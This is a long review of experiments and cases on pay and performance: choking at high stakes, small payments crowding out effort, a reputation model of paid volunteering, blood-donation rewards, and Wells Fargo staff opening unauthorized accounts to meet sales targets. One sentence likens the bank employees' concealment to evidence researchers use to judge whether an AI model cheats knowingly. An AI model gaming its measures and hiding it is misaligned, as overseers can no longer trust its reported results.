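Difficulty also mattered in the best-known brain-imaging study of choking in people. Chib, De Martino and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives Are Driven by Loss Aversion*, had 18 people steer a virtual weight on a spring to a target. After 500 practice trials, the researchers set target sizes so that each person would succeed about 80 percent of the time on easy trials and 60 percent on hard ones. The next day, the participants played for prizes from nothing to $100 in a brain scanner. Performance on hard trials improved with the prize up to a point and then fell, while performance on easy trials did not change significantly.

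In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, rose with the size of the prize when the prize appeared on the screen. During the movement, it fell as the prize grew. People whose activity fell more did worse at $100, with a correlation of 0.70. Chib and colleagues proposed that people start to treat the $100 as already theirs and, once they move, respond to the prospect of losing it.

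They tested this with a separate set of gambles that measured loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Among 32 people, including 20 new participants, the more loss-averse did worse at high stakes on the hard trials, with a correlation of 0.53. The less loss-averse kept improving as the prize grew.

The main objection is that the link to loss aversion may not hold up. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation between people, and a later experiment, *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure*, found no significant effect of loss aversion on choking, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The stakes were also smaller than they sound, because Chib and colleagues paid for only one trial, drawn at random from 300. A $100 prize was therefore worth about 33 cents on average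 when a person played for it. They chose this method so that people would treat each trial separately, and people may have done so.

Professional athletes play for real stakes and are highly motivated. Smoulder and colleagues examined field goals, kicks worth three points, in the National Football League's regular seasons from 2001 to 2019. Kickers made 75 percent of attempts from 40 to 55 yards. When fewer than two minutes remained and the kick would tie or win the game, they made 66 percent.

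Part of the nine-point gap may come from harder kicks. A team that is two points behind with seconds left may have to try a 54-yard kick into the wind that it would have declined in the first quarter. Chib and colleagues object more broadly to studies of golf putts and soccer penalties because sporting situations vary too much and lack experimental control. The monkey experiment avoids this problem because the computer drew the reward at random for reaches of the same difficulty.

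The monkeys' success rate, the measure that earned them liquid, followed an inverted U as the reward grew. As in the Indian games, there was no gap between measure and goal, since Smoulder and colleagues wanted successful reaches and rewarded them. Goodhart's law would be a forced explanation even if the monkeys pursued accuracy, a stand-in for success, at the expense of speed, because they were not rewarded for accuracy itself. A smaller jackpot would have helped and, judging by Monkey E, a more frequent one might have too.

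## Students in Haifa paid a little for right answers

People choke when a great deal is at stake. They may also do worse for a small payment than for none. Testing this requires a group that earns nothing for good results, which the Indian games lacked. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes two experiments in Israel that included such a group.

Two economists gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to solve 50 problems from a test that screens university applicants. They picked problems in reasoning and calculation, where a right answer would depend mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels (about $17) for staying to the end. One group of 40 heard nothing about further pay. The other three groups of 40 earned an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per right answer. At 0.1 shekel, about three US cents, a perfect paper would have added 5 shekels to the 60.

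The other experiment took place on one of Israel's donation days, when high-school students go from door to door in pairs to collect for a charity. All the pairs heard a talk about the importance of the cause and learned that the organizers would publish what each pair collected. A third of the pairs also expected to receive 1 percent of what they collected, and another third 10 percent. The working paper reports 90 collectors, but its design has three treatments with 30 couples each and its table lists 90 couples, so there must have been 180 students. *内発的動機付けのクラウディング・アウト効果と外在的動機付けの相対価格効果*, a Japanese review of the published article by 鵜野 and 高橋, also gives 180. It adds that the students knew their share would come from research funds, so accepting it took nothing from the charity.

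| Task | Payment | Average result | Achieved nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | none per answer | 28.4 right answers | 4 of 40 students |
| Test | 0.1 shekel per answer | 23.1 | 8 of 40 |
| Test | 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 | none |
| Test | 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 | none |
| Collecting | none | 238.7 shekels | 3 of 30 couples |
| Collecting | 1 percent | 153.7 | 9 of 30 |
| Collecting | 10 percent | 219.3 | 2 of 30 |

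Both sets of results dip at the smallest payment and then rise, the reverse of an inverted U. Apart from a slight slip from 34.7 to 34.1, which could easily be chance, Gneezy and Rustichini found no case in which a higher positive payment gave a worse result than a lower one. They describe the dip as a jump between two curves. They think people follow one curve when nobody mentions money and another, rising curve when somebody does, and that in the test the two cross somewhere between 0.1 and 1 shekel. Gneezy and Rustichini guess that an even smaller payment would have done even more harm. Students could earn at most 150 shekels per test on top of the fee, far too little to look for the drop that the Indian players suffered at very high stakes.

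As pay rose, the collectors' results recovered less fully than the students'. Couples paid 10 percent did no better than volunteers, although each couple earned about 22 shekels on average. The experiment may also have understated the volunteers' advantage, because each couple carried receipts for only 500 shekels. Five volunteer couples used all their receipts, compared with one couple paid 1 percent and three paid 10 percent.

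Few people expect a small payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students 1 shekel for every right answer a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker 0.1 shekel of it. Of the 53, 46 chose to pay. Based on average scores, they kept about 21 shekels each and would have kept 28 by paying nothing. When 25 students faced a similar choice about the collectors, 19 preferred a pair paid 1 percent of what they collected.

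### Eleven students who barely tried

Students who were paid nothing averaged 28.4 right answers, against 23.1 for those offered the small payment, a difference with a p-value of .0875. If the small payment made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in almost 9 out of 100 such experiments. Gneezy and Rustichini call it significant because they use a cut-off of 10 percent instead of the usual 5. Scores varied so much within each group that a 95 percent interval for the payment's true effect runs from about 1 more right answer to nearly 12 fewer. The evidence that a larger payment raises scores is much stronger, with a p-value of .0004 for the improvement between 0.1 and 1 shekel.

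The dip among the collectors is about as uncertain, with a p-value of .0977. But the two experiments tested the same prediction on different people, and a standard way of combining them gives a p-value of about .02. Together they are fair evidence that the small payments did harm, assuming the economists ran no others like them.

Most of the gap between the 0.1-shekel group and the group paid nothing per answer came from students who hardly tried. Nobody in the two better-paid groups scored under 16, so Gneezy and Rustichini treated 16 as the lowest score a student who tried would get. Eleven students in the 0.1-shekel group scored below that, compared with six in the group paid nothing per answer. Eight of the eleven got no answers right, although they had to stay for the whole session to collect their 60 shekels. If the 0.1-shekel group had also had only six such students, and everyone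 else had performed as they did, it would have averaged about 26.5 answers and the gap would have been about two thirds smaller.

Without the low scorers, the averages are 33.1 and 30.7 and the difference is no longer significant (p = .26). The dip can still be real, because if a small payment makes some people refuse to try, leaving those people out also removes the effect. The loss of significance suggests that students mostly chose between trying and not trying, and rarely tried just a little less. The collectors showed the same pattern. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out couples who raised less than 100 shekels, the difference between volunteers and couples paid 1 percent became negligible.

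They also compared the best 20 students in each group and found a gap of about four answers, with a p-value of .0381, which they take as a sign that the payment affected strong students too. This p-value is too low, because sorting students by result and then splitting each group in half removes much of the chance variation that the gap should be compared with. The p-values for the best 20 and the worst 20 (.0299) are both lower than the one for all 40 together, although each half contains less information. Some of the students who refused to try may also have been strong, and their absence would lower the average of the top half.

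In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, the economists Rydval and Ortmann reanalyzed the scores and argued that ability mattered more than pay. The medians of any two payment groups differed by at most 13 answers, but within the group earning 3 shekels, the best student got 34 more answers right than the worst. They attributed the spread within groups to ability, since students offered the same pay probably made a similar effort.

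Rydval and Ortmann are probably right about ability, but their comparison is lopsided, because the gap between the best and worst of 40 people will nearly always be larger than the gap between two typical ones. Their point doesn't undermine the dip either, since they accept that the worst performers at 0.1 shekel were refusing to perform, possibly because the offer insulted them. The spread in ability mainly makes a payment effect hard to detect with 40 people in a group.

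### What a price can change

The small payments reduced effort, which made results worse, as in crowding out. Three cents an answer is unlikely to have made anyone choke. An earnings target cannot explain the dip, since the unpaid students and volunteers did better. Goodhart's law cannot explain it either, since right answers and donations were the goal as well as the measure. It is harder to tell whether effort fell because the students and volunteers lost intrinsic motivation.

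Gneezy and Rustichini discuss several interpretations in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) and prefer one based on the contract. A student who accepts 60 shekels to take a test does not know exactly what she owes in return. If nobody mentions pay per answer, she may conclude that the fee covers a fair effort and make that effort. If she is offered 0.1 shekel per answer, she may instead see the test as piecework that pays too little to be worth doing. This could happen even if she enjoyed the problems as much as before.

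On this view, whether a payment is small depends on what it is for. Gneezy and Rustichini imagine a professor who has to move to a smaller office and gets an extra $200 a month in compensation. This might be worse than getting nothing because, although $200 is not a trivial sum, it puts a low price on something the professor had not thought of as for sale.

Another explanation, from a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, is that a payment can discourage people by what it implies. The person setting the pay usually knows more about the task than the person doing it, and may also know something about the worker's ability. An offer of extra money can therefore suggest that the work is hard or boring, or that the employer doubts the worker can do it. A large payment may make up for this discouragement, but a tiny one adds almost no money to offset it.

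The third explanation, from psychologists, is that a reward replaces the reasons people had for doing a task. People who are paid to solve puzzles conclude that they solve them for the money. When the money stops, or is too little to matter, they have little reason left to solve them. The collectors may also have cared about how a good deed looks when someone pays for it.

### A dollar a puzzle

The psychologists' explanation goes back to an experiment that Edward Deci published in 1971, which Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) describe in *Beyond Reinforcement*. Deci had 24 students assemble three-dimensional puzzle pieces into set shapes in three sessions on different days. In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle solved, while the other group did not know about the payments. In the third, the experimenter told the paid group that the budget had run out.

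Deci measured intrinsic motivation by what the students did when they thought nobody was watching. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing. A hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Students who had earned money spent much less of the break on the puzzles in the third session than in the first. The other students also spent less time on them, but the drop was smaller.

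The evidence was thin. Even Deci's longtime collaborator Richard Ryan and his colleagues call the experiment underpowered and its result only marginally significant. Deci's follow-up at a college newspaper had eight participants in two teams of headline writers. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, that team's speed improved little, while the other team kept getting faster. With only one team in each condition, some other difference between the teams could have caused the result. In another puzzle experiment, Deci praised students instead of paying them, and they kept their interest.

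Deci measured what people did after the reward had ended, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini measured how well people did while it was on offer. Lost interest could explain the lower scores in Haifa if students lost it immediately and three cents an answer was too little to make up for it. But then the students earning 1 or 3 shekels should have lost interest too and worked for the money instead, and comparing test scores cannot detect that loss.

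### A fine for late parents

A study of fines did follow people after the incentive ended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers fined parents 10 shekels per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centers dropped the fine without explanation.

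| Late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centers with the fine and stayed high after the fine was removed. All six had more late arrivals during the fine than before it, while the other four hardly changed. A babysitter in Haifa charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine was about the price of the half hour of care that the latest parents needed.

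In the popular interpretation, parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini give more weight to what parents learned. The original contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine showed that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Parents tested this over the next three or four weeks, and when the fine ended they still had no reason to expect anything worse.

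This account requires only new information, with no loss of goodwill. But the figures would look the same if the parents had stopped feeling guilty and the guilt never returned, and nobody asked them how they felt. The study does establish that a weak incentive can start a change that outlasts it, so a small fine or bonus may not be a harmless trial. The two economists acknowledge that a very large fine would presumably have worked.

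### A test in Toulouse without a dip

Dessí and Rustichini (2011), in *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, tried to determine whether a small payment does harm because it is a bad signal or because it turns the session into a contract, a matter of money. They gave 278 students in Toulouse 27 problems from a standard intelligence test, in which they had to find the missing figure in a pattern. Some students received a flat 15 euros, others received the same fee plus one cent per right answer, and a third group could choose whether to take the extra cent. Students who choose the payment themselves receive no signal, so if the signal causes the harm, they should do better than students who are given the payment without a choice. If the contract causes the harm, choosing should not help.

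The experiment could not settle the question because scores did not fall when students were offered the extra cent. Students with only the flat fee averaged 18.0 right answers, those with the extra cent 18.2, and those who chose the cent 18.8. Students who earned 1 euro per answer and no fee averaged 19.4, and none of the differences was significant. The high-paid students spent about 10 percent longer on the test, so the money increased effort but improved accuracy little, as it did among the students in Nairobi.

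Dessí and Rustichini still favor the contract explanation. They think the students in Toulouse saw a rare chance to compare their intelligence with their classmates', so the purpose of the session was clear whatever the pay. That may be so, but the Haifa students had also heard that they were taking "a sort of an IQ test". The main difference Dessí and Rustichini can point to is that the Haifa problems came from a familiar admissions test.

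In a second experiment, 81 of the Toulouse students took another short test, and each decided how much another participant would earn per answer. This made money hard to ignore, and scores then rose with pay, especially among the more able students. The result fits the idea that people respond to whatever a session seems to be about. But students offered higher rates to people who had done well before, so pay partly followed ability. The analysis adjusts for this with a rough measure of ability, the number of right answers per second on the first test.

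A tiny payment did not lower scores in Toulouse, which weakens the case that such payments generally do harm. The groups with and without the extra cent had 36 and 51 students, about as many as in Haifa, and scored nearly the same. If tiny payments do lower scores, they do so only under conditions that researchers can't yet specify in advance.

### How common is crowding out?

Psychologists have collected far more evidence on what happens after a reward ends. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies. People who had been rewarded for a task later chose to give it less time or effort. The drop was 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 when it was for completing the task, and 0.28 when it was for doing the task well. An effect of 0.40 puts the average rewarded person below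 about two thirds of the unrewarded people.

A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the effect was minimal and of little importance for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, call that analysis seriously flawed. They were defending a theory that one of them had founded, so they were not neutral, though that doesn't make them wrong.

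The more damaging criticism concerns the experiments in such analyses. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and object that typical ones do not report a full set of performance measures, which might reveal conflicting results. Deci, for example, timed the headlines in his newspaper experiment but did not judge their quality. If researchers measure several things and report only the one that declined, pooling 128 studies will not correct the bias.

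Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also ran their own field experiment using Deci's design, with pay for an enjoyable activity in one session and none, unexpectedly, in the next. The participants were students willing to taste and rate cookies without pay. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, report that an earlier version of the study found no crowding out. This is a serious problem for the theory, because enjoyable activities are where pay should crowd out motivation.

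Huffman and Bognanno found crowding out in a paid job, where the theory predicts it less clearly. A start-up hired 39 people at $18 an hour to persuade visitors at a street festival to register for its payment service by text message. After about an hour, 20 of the workers learned that they would earn an extra $5 per registration for the next hour only. They signed up more people than the other 19 while the bonus lasted. After it ended, their output gradually fell below that of the workers who had never had a bonus.

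The Haifa test could not detect this kind of loss, because a large payment can hide a decline in motivation for as long as the payment lasts. The explanation is uncertain. The workers with the bonus may have worn themselves out, although a follow-up survey gave little support to that idea. They may also have resented doing the same work without the $5 bonus they had just earned, which is a complaint about pay and not a loss of interest in the work. Some workers in the survey reported reduced motivation, but a minority said the bonus had made them more motivated, so the average effect may depend on whom an employer hires.

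## Paying people for good deeds

Crowding out could also set in at higher payments, although the results in Haifa might suggest that it is a problem only when pay is too low. Good deeds would then become rarer as a moderate reward grows, and on a plot of results against pay, that decline would look like choking.

In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying blood donors might reduce the supply of blood. Economists were skeptical at first, but Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, worked out how this could happen. In their earlier model, workers inferred something about the task or themselves from an offer of pay. In the 2006 model, a payment changes what other people conclude about the person who accepts it.

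### What onlookers can infer

Each person in the model chooses how much good to do, *a*, such as hours of volunteering, at a payment of *y* dollars an hour. In simpler letters than the originals, the person chooses the *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

(v + w·y)·a − C(a) + μ·E(v | a, y) − λ·E(w | a, y)

Here *v* is how much the person values an hour of the deed for its own sake, *w* is how much they value a dollar, and C(a) is the burden in time and trouble. The last two terms concern reputation. E(v | a, y) and E(w | a, y) are other people's best guesses at *v* and *w* when they know the hours worked and the rate of pay. The weights μ and λ measure how much the person wants to look kind and to avoid looking greedy, respectively.

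Onlookers cannot see *v* and *w* separately. Someone who volunteers for nothing must care about the cause, but someone who does it for $20 an hour may care about the cause or about the $20. Suppose *v* and *w* vary independently across people and follow normal distributions, and let θ be the spread of *w* divided by the spread of *v*. When a person gives more than the average, onlookers then attribute only a share of the difference to kindness, namely

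1 / (1 + θ²y²).

The share is 1 when there is no payment and shrinks as the payment grows. The same discount applied to high scores in the simplest regressional version of Goodhart's law. Here the good deed is the measure of kindness, and paying for it adds error.

A higher payment therefore gives volunteers more money per hour but makes volunteering look less generous. It attracts people who care about money and may drive away some of those who cared most about the cause, so total volunteering can rise or fall.

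### When more pay buys less

To find out when the total falls, Bénabou and Tirole assume that the cost is ka²/2, where *k* sets how quickly extra hours become burdensome, and that everyone cares equally about reputation. With bars for averages, the average amount of good done is

ā(y) = (v̄ + w̄y)/k + μ/(1 + θ²y²) − λθ²y/(1 + θ²y²),

and a slightly higher payment reduces it wherever

w̄/k < μ · 2θ²y/(1 + θ²y²)² + λ · θ²(1 − θ²y²)/(1 + θ²y²)².

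The left side is the number of hours an extra dollar adds directly. The right side is the number it removes through reputation, first because the deed earns less credit for kindness and then because it becomes stronger evidence of greed.

The table gives average hours of volunteering per year in an invented example with v̄ = 2, w̄ = 0.4, k = 1, θ = 0.1 and μ = 10. Nobody in the example worries about looking greedy, so λ = 0.

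| Payment per hour | Hours from caring and pay | Hours from wanting to look kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| $2 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| $5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| $10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| $12 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| $20 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| $30 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |

Volunteering rises with pay up to about $2.20 an hour, falls until pay reaches about $12.10, and then rises again. At $5, an extra dollar directly adds 0.4 hours of volunteering but takes away 0.64 through reputation. At $20, the loss through reputation is only 0.16 hours, because onlookers already give volunteers little credit for kindness. A charity that pays $20 an hour gets 12 hours from each volunteer at a cost of $240, the same number of hours as if it paid nothing.

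Higher pay can reduce volunteering only if people care strongly about their reputation. With λ = 0, this requires μ to be greater than about 1.54 · w̄/(kθ), which is 6.2 in the example. If people care less about their reputation, more pay always brings more volunteering.

Worry about looking greedy matters most at small payments. If λ is greater than w̄/(kθ²), which is 40 in the example, volunteering falls from the first cent, as results did in Haifa. Bénabou and Tirole explain that any payment above zero turns the deed from a sacrifice into a source of profit. But this is true only for people who have nothing better to do with their time, such as students already in a laboratory. For volunteers who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, the change comes at $15 an hour. A problem that appears at small payments in an experiment could therefore appear at a substantial wage outside it.

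With suitable values of μ, λ and θ, the model can produce a steady rise, a dip at zero or a decline in the middle, so finding a curve of any of these shapes does little to confirm it. A more distinctive implication is that the decline should depend on who is watching.

### Telling it from choking and gaming

Unlike people who choke, people in the image model choose to do less, so fewer should take part or those who do should put in less effort. The decline should also disappear when people act in private, because the payment can't hurt their reputation if nobody sees what they do.

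Better results in private are not enough to confirm the image model, because the Chicago students also solved more anagrams when nobody was watching. But an audience made those students do worse at the same pay, whereas in the image model an audience makes unpaid people do more good. Bénabou and Tirole also allow that people judge themselves by their actions, much as an onlooker would, so their model could still hold if payment reduced good deeds in private too. That result would, however, remove the main reason to prefer their model to other explanations of crowding out.

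Gaming is easier to rule out as an explanation here. When a payment puts people off volunteering, they don't fake anything, and the charity records fewer hours because they work fewer hours. Blood donation is a partial exception, because a donor who wants the money may hide an illness, which raises the number of pints collected without adding usable blood.

An experiment called Click for Charity tested the role of an audience with 161 Princeton undergraduates. Each student had up to five minutes to press the X and Z keys in turn. Every pair of presses earned money for a charity, starting at one cent a pair and falling in steps, so that 600 pairs raised $3.50. The experimenters randomly decided whether each student would receive the same amount personally and, separately, whether they would have to tell the others in the room afterwards how much they had earned for the charity and for themselves.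 For students assigned to the American Red Cross, which 92 percent of students on campus viewed favorably, the average numbers of pairs were as follows.

| | No personal payment | Personal payment |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 517 | 737 |
| In public | 900 | 814 |

In private, the payment raised effort by 220 pairs. In public, effort was 86 pairs lower with the payment than without it. That drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the private and public responses to payment was statistically significant. Other students worked for the National Rifle Association, which most of the campus viewed unfavorably. An audience did not significantly change their effort when they were unpaid, so the Red Cross students were probably not just showing off how fast they could type.

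To check whether the students working in public for the Red Cross were already pressing as fast as they could, the experimenters offered 26 more students up to $20 in bonuses for speed. These students averaged 1,290 pairs, so most of those working in public could have pressed faster.

A version in an MIT gym, where 151 people cycled to raise money for charity, gave a similar but weaker result. With a personal payment, people rode 0.56 miles farther in private but no farther in public. The experimenters introduced the payment in the last weeks of the campaign instead of assigning it at random, so people who came then may have differed from those who came earlier.

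These experiments are good evidence that payment weakens the motive to look good. They do not show that more pay ever brings fewer good deeds, because the drop in the public condition was not significant and the experiments used only one payment schedule. To trace the decline in the invented example, an experiment would need at least four or five pay rates, each tested with and without an audience.

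### Blood for seven dollars, and for a gift card

Mellström and Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim directly in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*. They offered 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, who were not yet blood donors the health examination required to become donors. One group was offered no payment, a second could earn 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

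| Share who agreed | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

The drop from 43 to 33 percent in the whole sample could be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, the data would fit anything from a true drop of 24 points to a true rise of 4. About a third of the men agreed in every group. Among the women, the payment cut the share who agreed by 22 points, and the option of giving the money away restored it.

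Bénabou and Tirole, who had seen an earlier draft, call these results a striking match for their model. If women care more about being seen as caring, they should give more when unpaid and be more easily put off by pay. If they were merely kinder on average, they would also give more when unpaid, but there would be no reason for pay to put them off. Participants' choices were also visible, since anyone who declined had to leave the room.

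Nobody measured how much the students cared about their image, so the match is less impressive than it seems. Mellström and Johannesson had no prior hypothesis about gender and acknowledge that their study was not designed to detect differences between men and women. A test for a difference between the sexes was highly significant, but it also tested for differences between faculties, and men at the teacher training faculty agreed much less often than other men. The result for women should be tested in a larger study before it is used to set policy on blood donation.

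In much larger American data, by contrast, rewards increased donations. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) analyzed nearly 14,000 Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment, and found that more valuable rewards increased donations more. The proportion of ineligible donors did not rise, which counts against the worry that people would conceal illnesses to get a reward. But a substantial part of the increase came from donors who left neighboring drives that offered no reward, so the total blood supply grew by less than donations at the rewarded drives.

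Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes a field experiment that the same three economists ran with some 100,000 donors. They offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15, and donations rose with the value of the card. According to Medical Xpress (2013), an advertised $5 card made people who had given blood before 26 percent more likely to give, and a $10 card made them 52 percent more likely. Because the organizers advertised the cards, other people could have suspected the donors of coming for the reward.

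The American evidence is much stronger on whether modest rewards bring in more blood at the drives that offer them. It does not contradict the image model, in which giving rises at low payments, falls at intermediate ones and rises again at high ones, but it shows no sign of the fall. The Swedish students had also never donated, while the American figures of 26 and 52 percent are for people who had. William Upton's 1973 research, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, found nearly the reverse, with payment attracting new donors but reducing donations by people who had regularly given for free.

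### Paying the keen and the reluctant

Upton's result suggests that the effect of a payment depends on how motivated people are initially. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, tested this idea as a way to reconcile two common rules, Gneezy and Rustichini's "pay enough or don't pay at all" and "pay, but not too much". They gave members of the general public a real-effort task and measured their motivation before, during and after a reward, which was a low payment, a high payment or a donation to charity.

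On average, the high payment was no more effective than the low one while it was on offer, which supports paying, but not too much. Payments improved performance only among people who started with little motivation, and neither rate crowded out their motivation. Among people who started highly motivated, the high payment strongly crowded out motivation. The donation to charity neither raised effort nor did harm.

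Chance alone is unlikely to explain why highly motivated people lost motivation under high pay. People who do unusually well on a first measurement tend to do less well on the next because some of them were lucky the first time, so highly motivated people could seem to lose motivation whatever the reward. But this would also have affected the people offered a donation, and their motivation held up.

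This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing harm from raising a payment that was already working. It falls well short of the decline in the model, because the average result was no worse under the high payment than under the low one. Large payments also do not always do this kind of damage. *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks* compared volunteers on a standard contract with people who received small or large financial rewards, and neither reward crowded out motivation or significantly changed effort. Non-financial rewards raised effort more, partly by appealing to people's commitment to the cause.

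## Sales targets and false accounts at Wells Fargo

Unlike volunteers put off by a payment, branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, reported more sales under stronger incentives, including accounts that no customer had asked for. The bank raised its sales targets almost every year until about 2013, then lowered them, and abolished them in 2016, so its records cover both rising and falling targets.

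Most of the figures come from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four independent directors led the inquiry, and their law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors had a motive to blame managers more than the board, and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail business, refused an interview on her lawyers' advice. But much of what they found about targets and misconduct also appears in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted as true in 2020.

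### Thirteen sales a day

The retail business tried to grow by cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It published a cross-sell ratio, the average number of products per household, and told investors that the ratio's steady rise proved the strategy worked. Branch bankers had to meet targets for a simpler measure, the number of products they sold per day. Checking accounts, savings accounts, debit cards and credit cards all counted.

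In the first quarter of 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter. The bonus rose to $500 at about 11 sales a day and $800 at 13. Over about 60 working days, going from nine to 13 sales a day meant roughly 240 extra sales for an extra $550, or a little over $2 each.

The bonus was only part of the incentive. Managers received daily rankings of their districts, and some called branches several times a day to ask about sales. After 2010 bankers' sales also affected their performance ratings, and many staff believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets. Dismissed employees blamed sales pressure much more often than bonuses. This explanation was convenient for them, but Wells Fargo's directors thought it fit the other evidence. The figure of $2 a sale therefore badly understates the incentive, which also included the chance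 of losing a job or a promotion.

Executives also deliberately set sales targets that they expected only half the regions to meet, calling them "50/50 plans." Each year's plan required growth over the previous year's sales, which included accounts that nobody used. A branch that had padded its total one year therefore had to pad it further the next.

### Accounts for the whole family

Staff at the bank also called manipulating sales "gaming". Some opened accounts or ordered cards in customers' names without asking them, and forged signatures on the forms. Employees got credit for a new account only if it held some money, in one case at least $100. They could move the money from another of the customer's accounts, or deposit their own and then withdraw it. The bank called this "simulated funding". Consultants later identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015,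 that may have been unauthorized and funded in this way.

Others signed up their relatives. One branch manager's husband, two daughters, brother and father had 81 accounts between them, including 24 in a teenage daughter's name. Bankers also held back accounts in December to count toward a sales campaign in January, when daily targets were higher.

Many of these employees knew that they were breaking the rules. The law firm reviewed 1,341 investigation files on people who had lost their jobs or resigned, and a majority of those people had admitted misconduct. The lawyers didn't choose the files at random and looked disproportionately at managers, so the proportion may not hold for everyone the bank dismissed.

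Attempts to hide the accounts are better evidence that employees knew they were cheating, because they do not depend on a confession. Some employees entered false phone numbers or their own email addresses so that the bank's customer surveys would not reach people who might complain. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 customers' phone numbers this way. According to the Justice Department, millions of customer accounts carried a Wells Fargo email address, a generic and incorrect phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. Concealment is useful evidence for the same reason when researchers ask whether an AI model cheats knowingly.

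Not every useless account was a case of gaming. One member of the planning staff compared some of them to a bread maker that a person buys and intends to use but never does. He admitted that it would be hard to tell these apart from accounts the bank should never have sold.

### Quality as the targets rose and fell

The bank tracked the quality of its sales with a funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. The table shows this rate with the direction of the sales targets and the number of sales misconduct reports each quarter.

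| Year | Sales targets | New accounts funded | Misconduct reports in one quarter | Resulting dismissals and resignations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | rising | about 90% | | |
| 2007 | rising | | 288 (April–June) | 61 |
| 2012 | rising | below 80% | | |
| 2013 | lowered slightly | rose somewhat | 1,469 (October–December) | 447 |
| 2014 | lowered again | still rising | falling | falling |
| 2016 | abolished in October | above 95% | 958 (January–March) | 162 |

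Wells Fargo took over another large bank, Wachovia, at the start of 2009, so some of the rise in reports reflects a larger staff. But between 2007 and the end of 2013, reports per employee nearly tripled, and dismissals and resignations per employee quadrupled.

Account quality recovered as the bank eased its targets, and ended higher than in 2005. The evidence would be stronger if the directors had published the size of the targets, not just whether they rose or fell. The directors and the Justice Department also differ slightly on when the targets began to fall. The directors found that the bank modestly reduced its targets for 2013, while the Justice Department says they rose nearly every year through 2013, but that after 2012 the bank regularly cut them partway through the year. Both say the lower targets were still too high for most staff to meet.

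The bank also made other changes at about the same time. In 2012 it introduced a report card on the quality of each branch's sales, and by the end of 2013 it had made the funding rate part of branch bankers' bonus plans. The *Los Angeles Times* published articles about the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013, and in early 2014 the bank stopped selling checking accounts in packages with other products. Any of these could have raised the funding rate even if the targets had stayed the same.

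The number of misconduct reports depends on how hard the bank was looking for misconduct. It peaked in the quarter when the newspaper articles appeared, during a large investigation in Los Angeles. The bank then paused its proactive monitoring for several months because senior staff worried about how many people it was firing. Reports could have fallen during the pause even if behavior had not improved.

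Simulated funding could also have raised the funding rate. The number of suspect accounts peaked in early 2012 and reached a second, slightly lower peak in the third quarter of 2013, the year the funding rate began to recover, so some of that first improvement may have been false. The number then fell steadily until the data end in July 2015, while the funding rate kept rising, so the later recovery is more credible. In Los Angeles, consultants excluded the suspect accounts and found the same trends in the funding rate.

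Making quality part of managers' pay had not been enough. From 2010, district managers risked a smaller bonus if their funding rate fell below 85 percent, yet the bank's overall rate fell to about 77 percent by September 2012. The head of the Arizona region told one district manager to keep the rate above 87.5 percent, but warned that a team would miss sales if customers funded every account. Staff have little reason to improve once they reach such a minimum.

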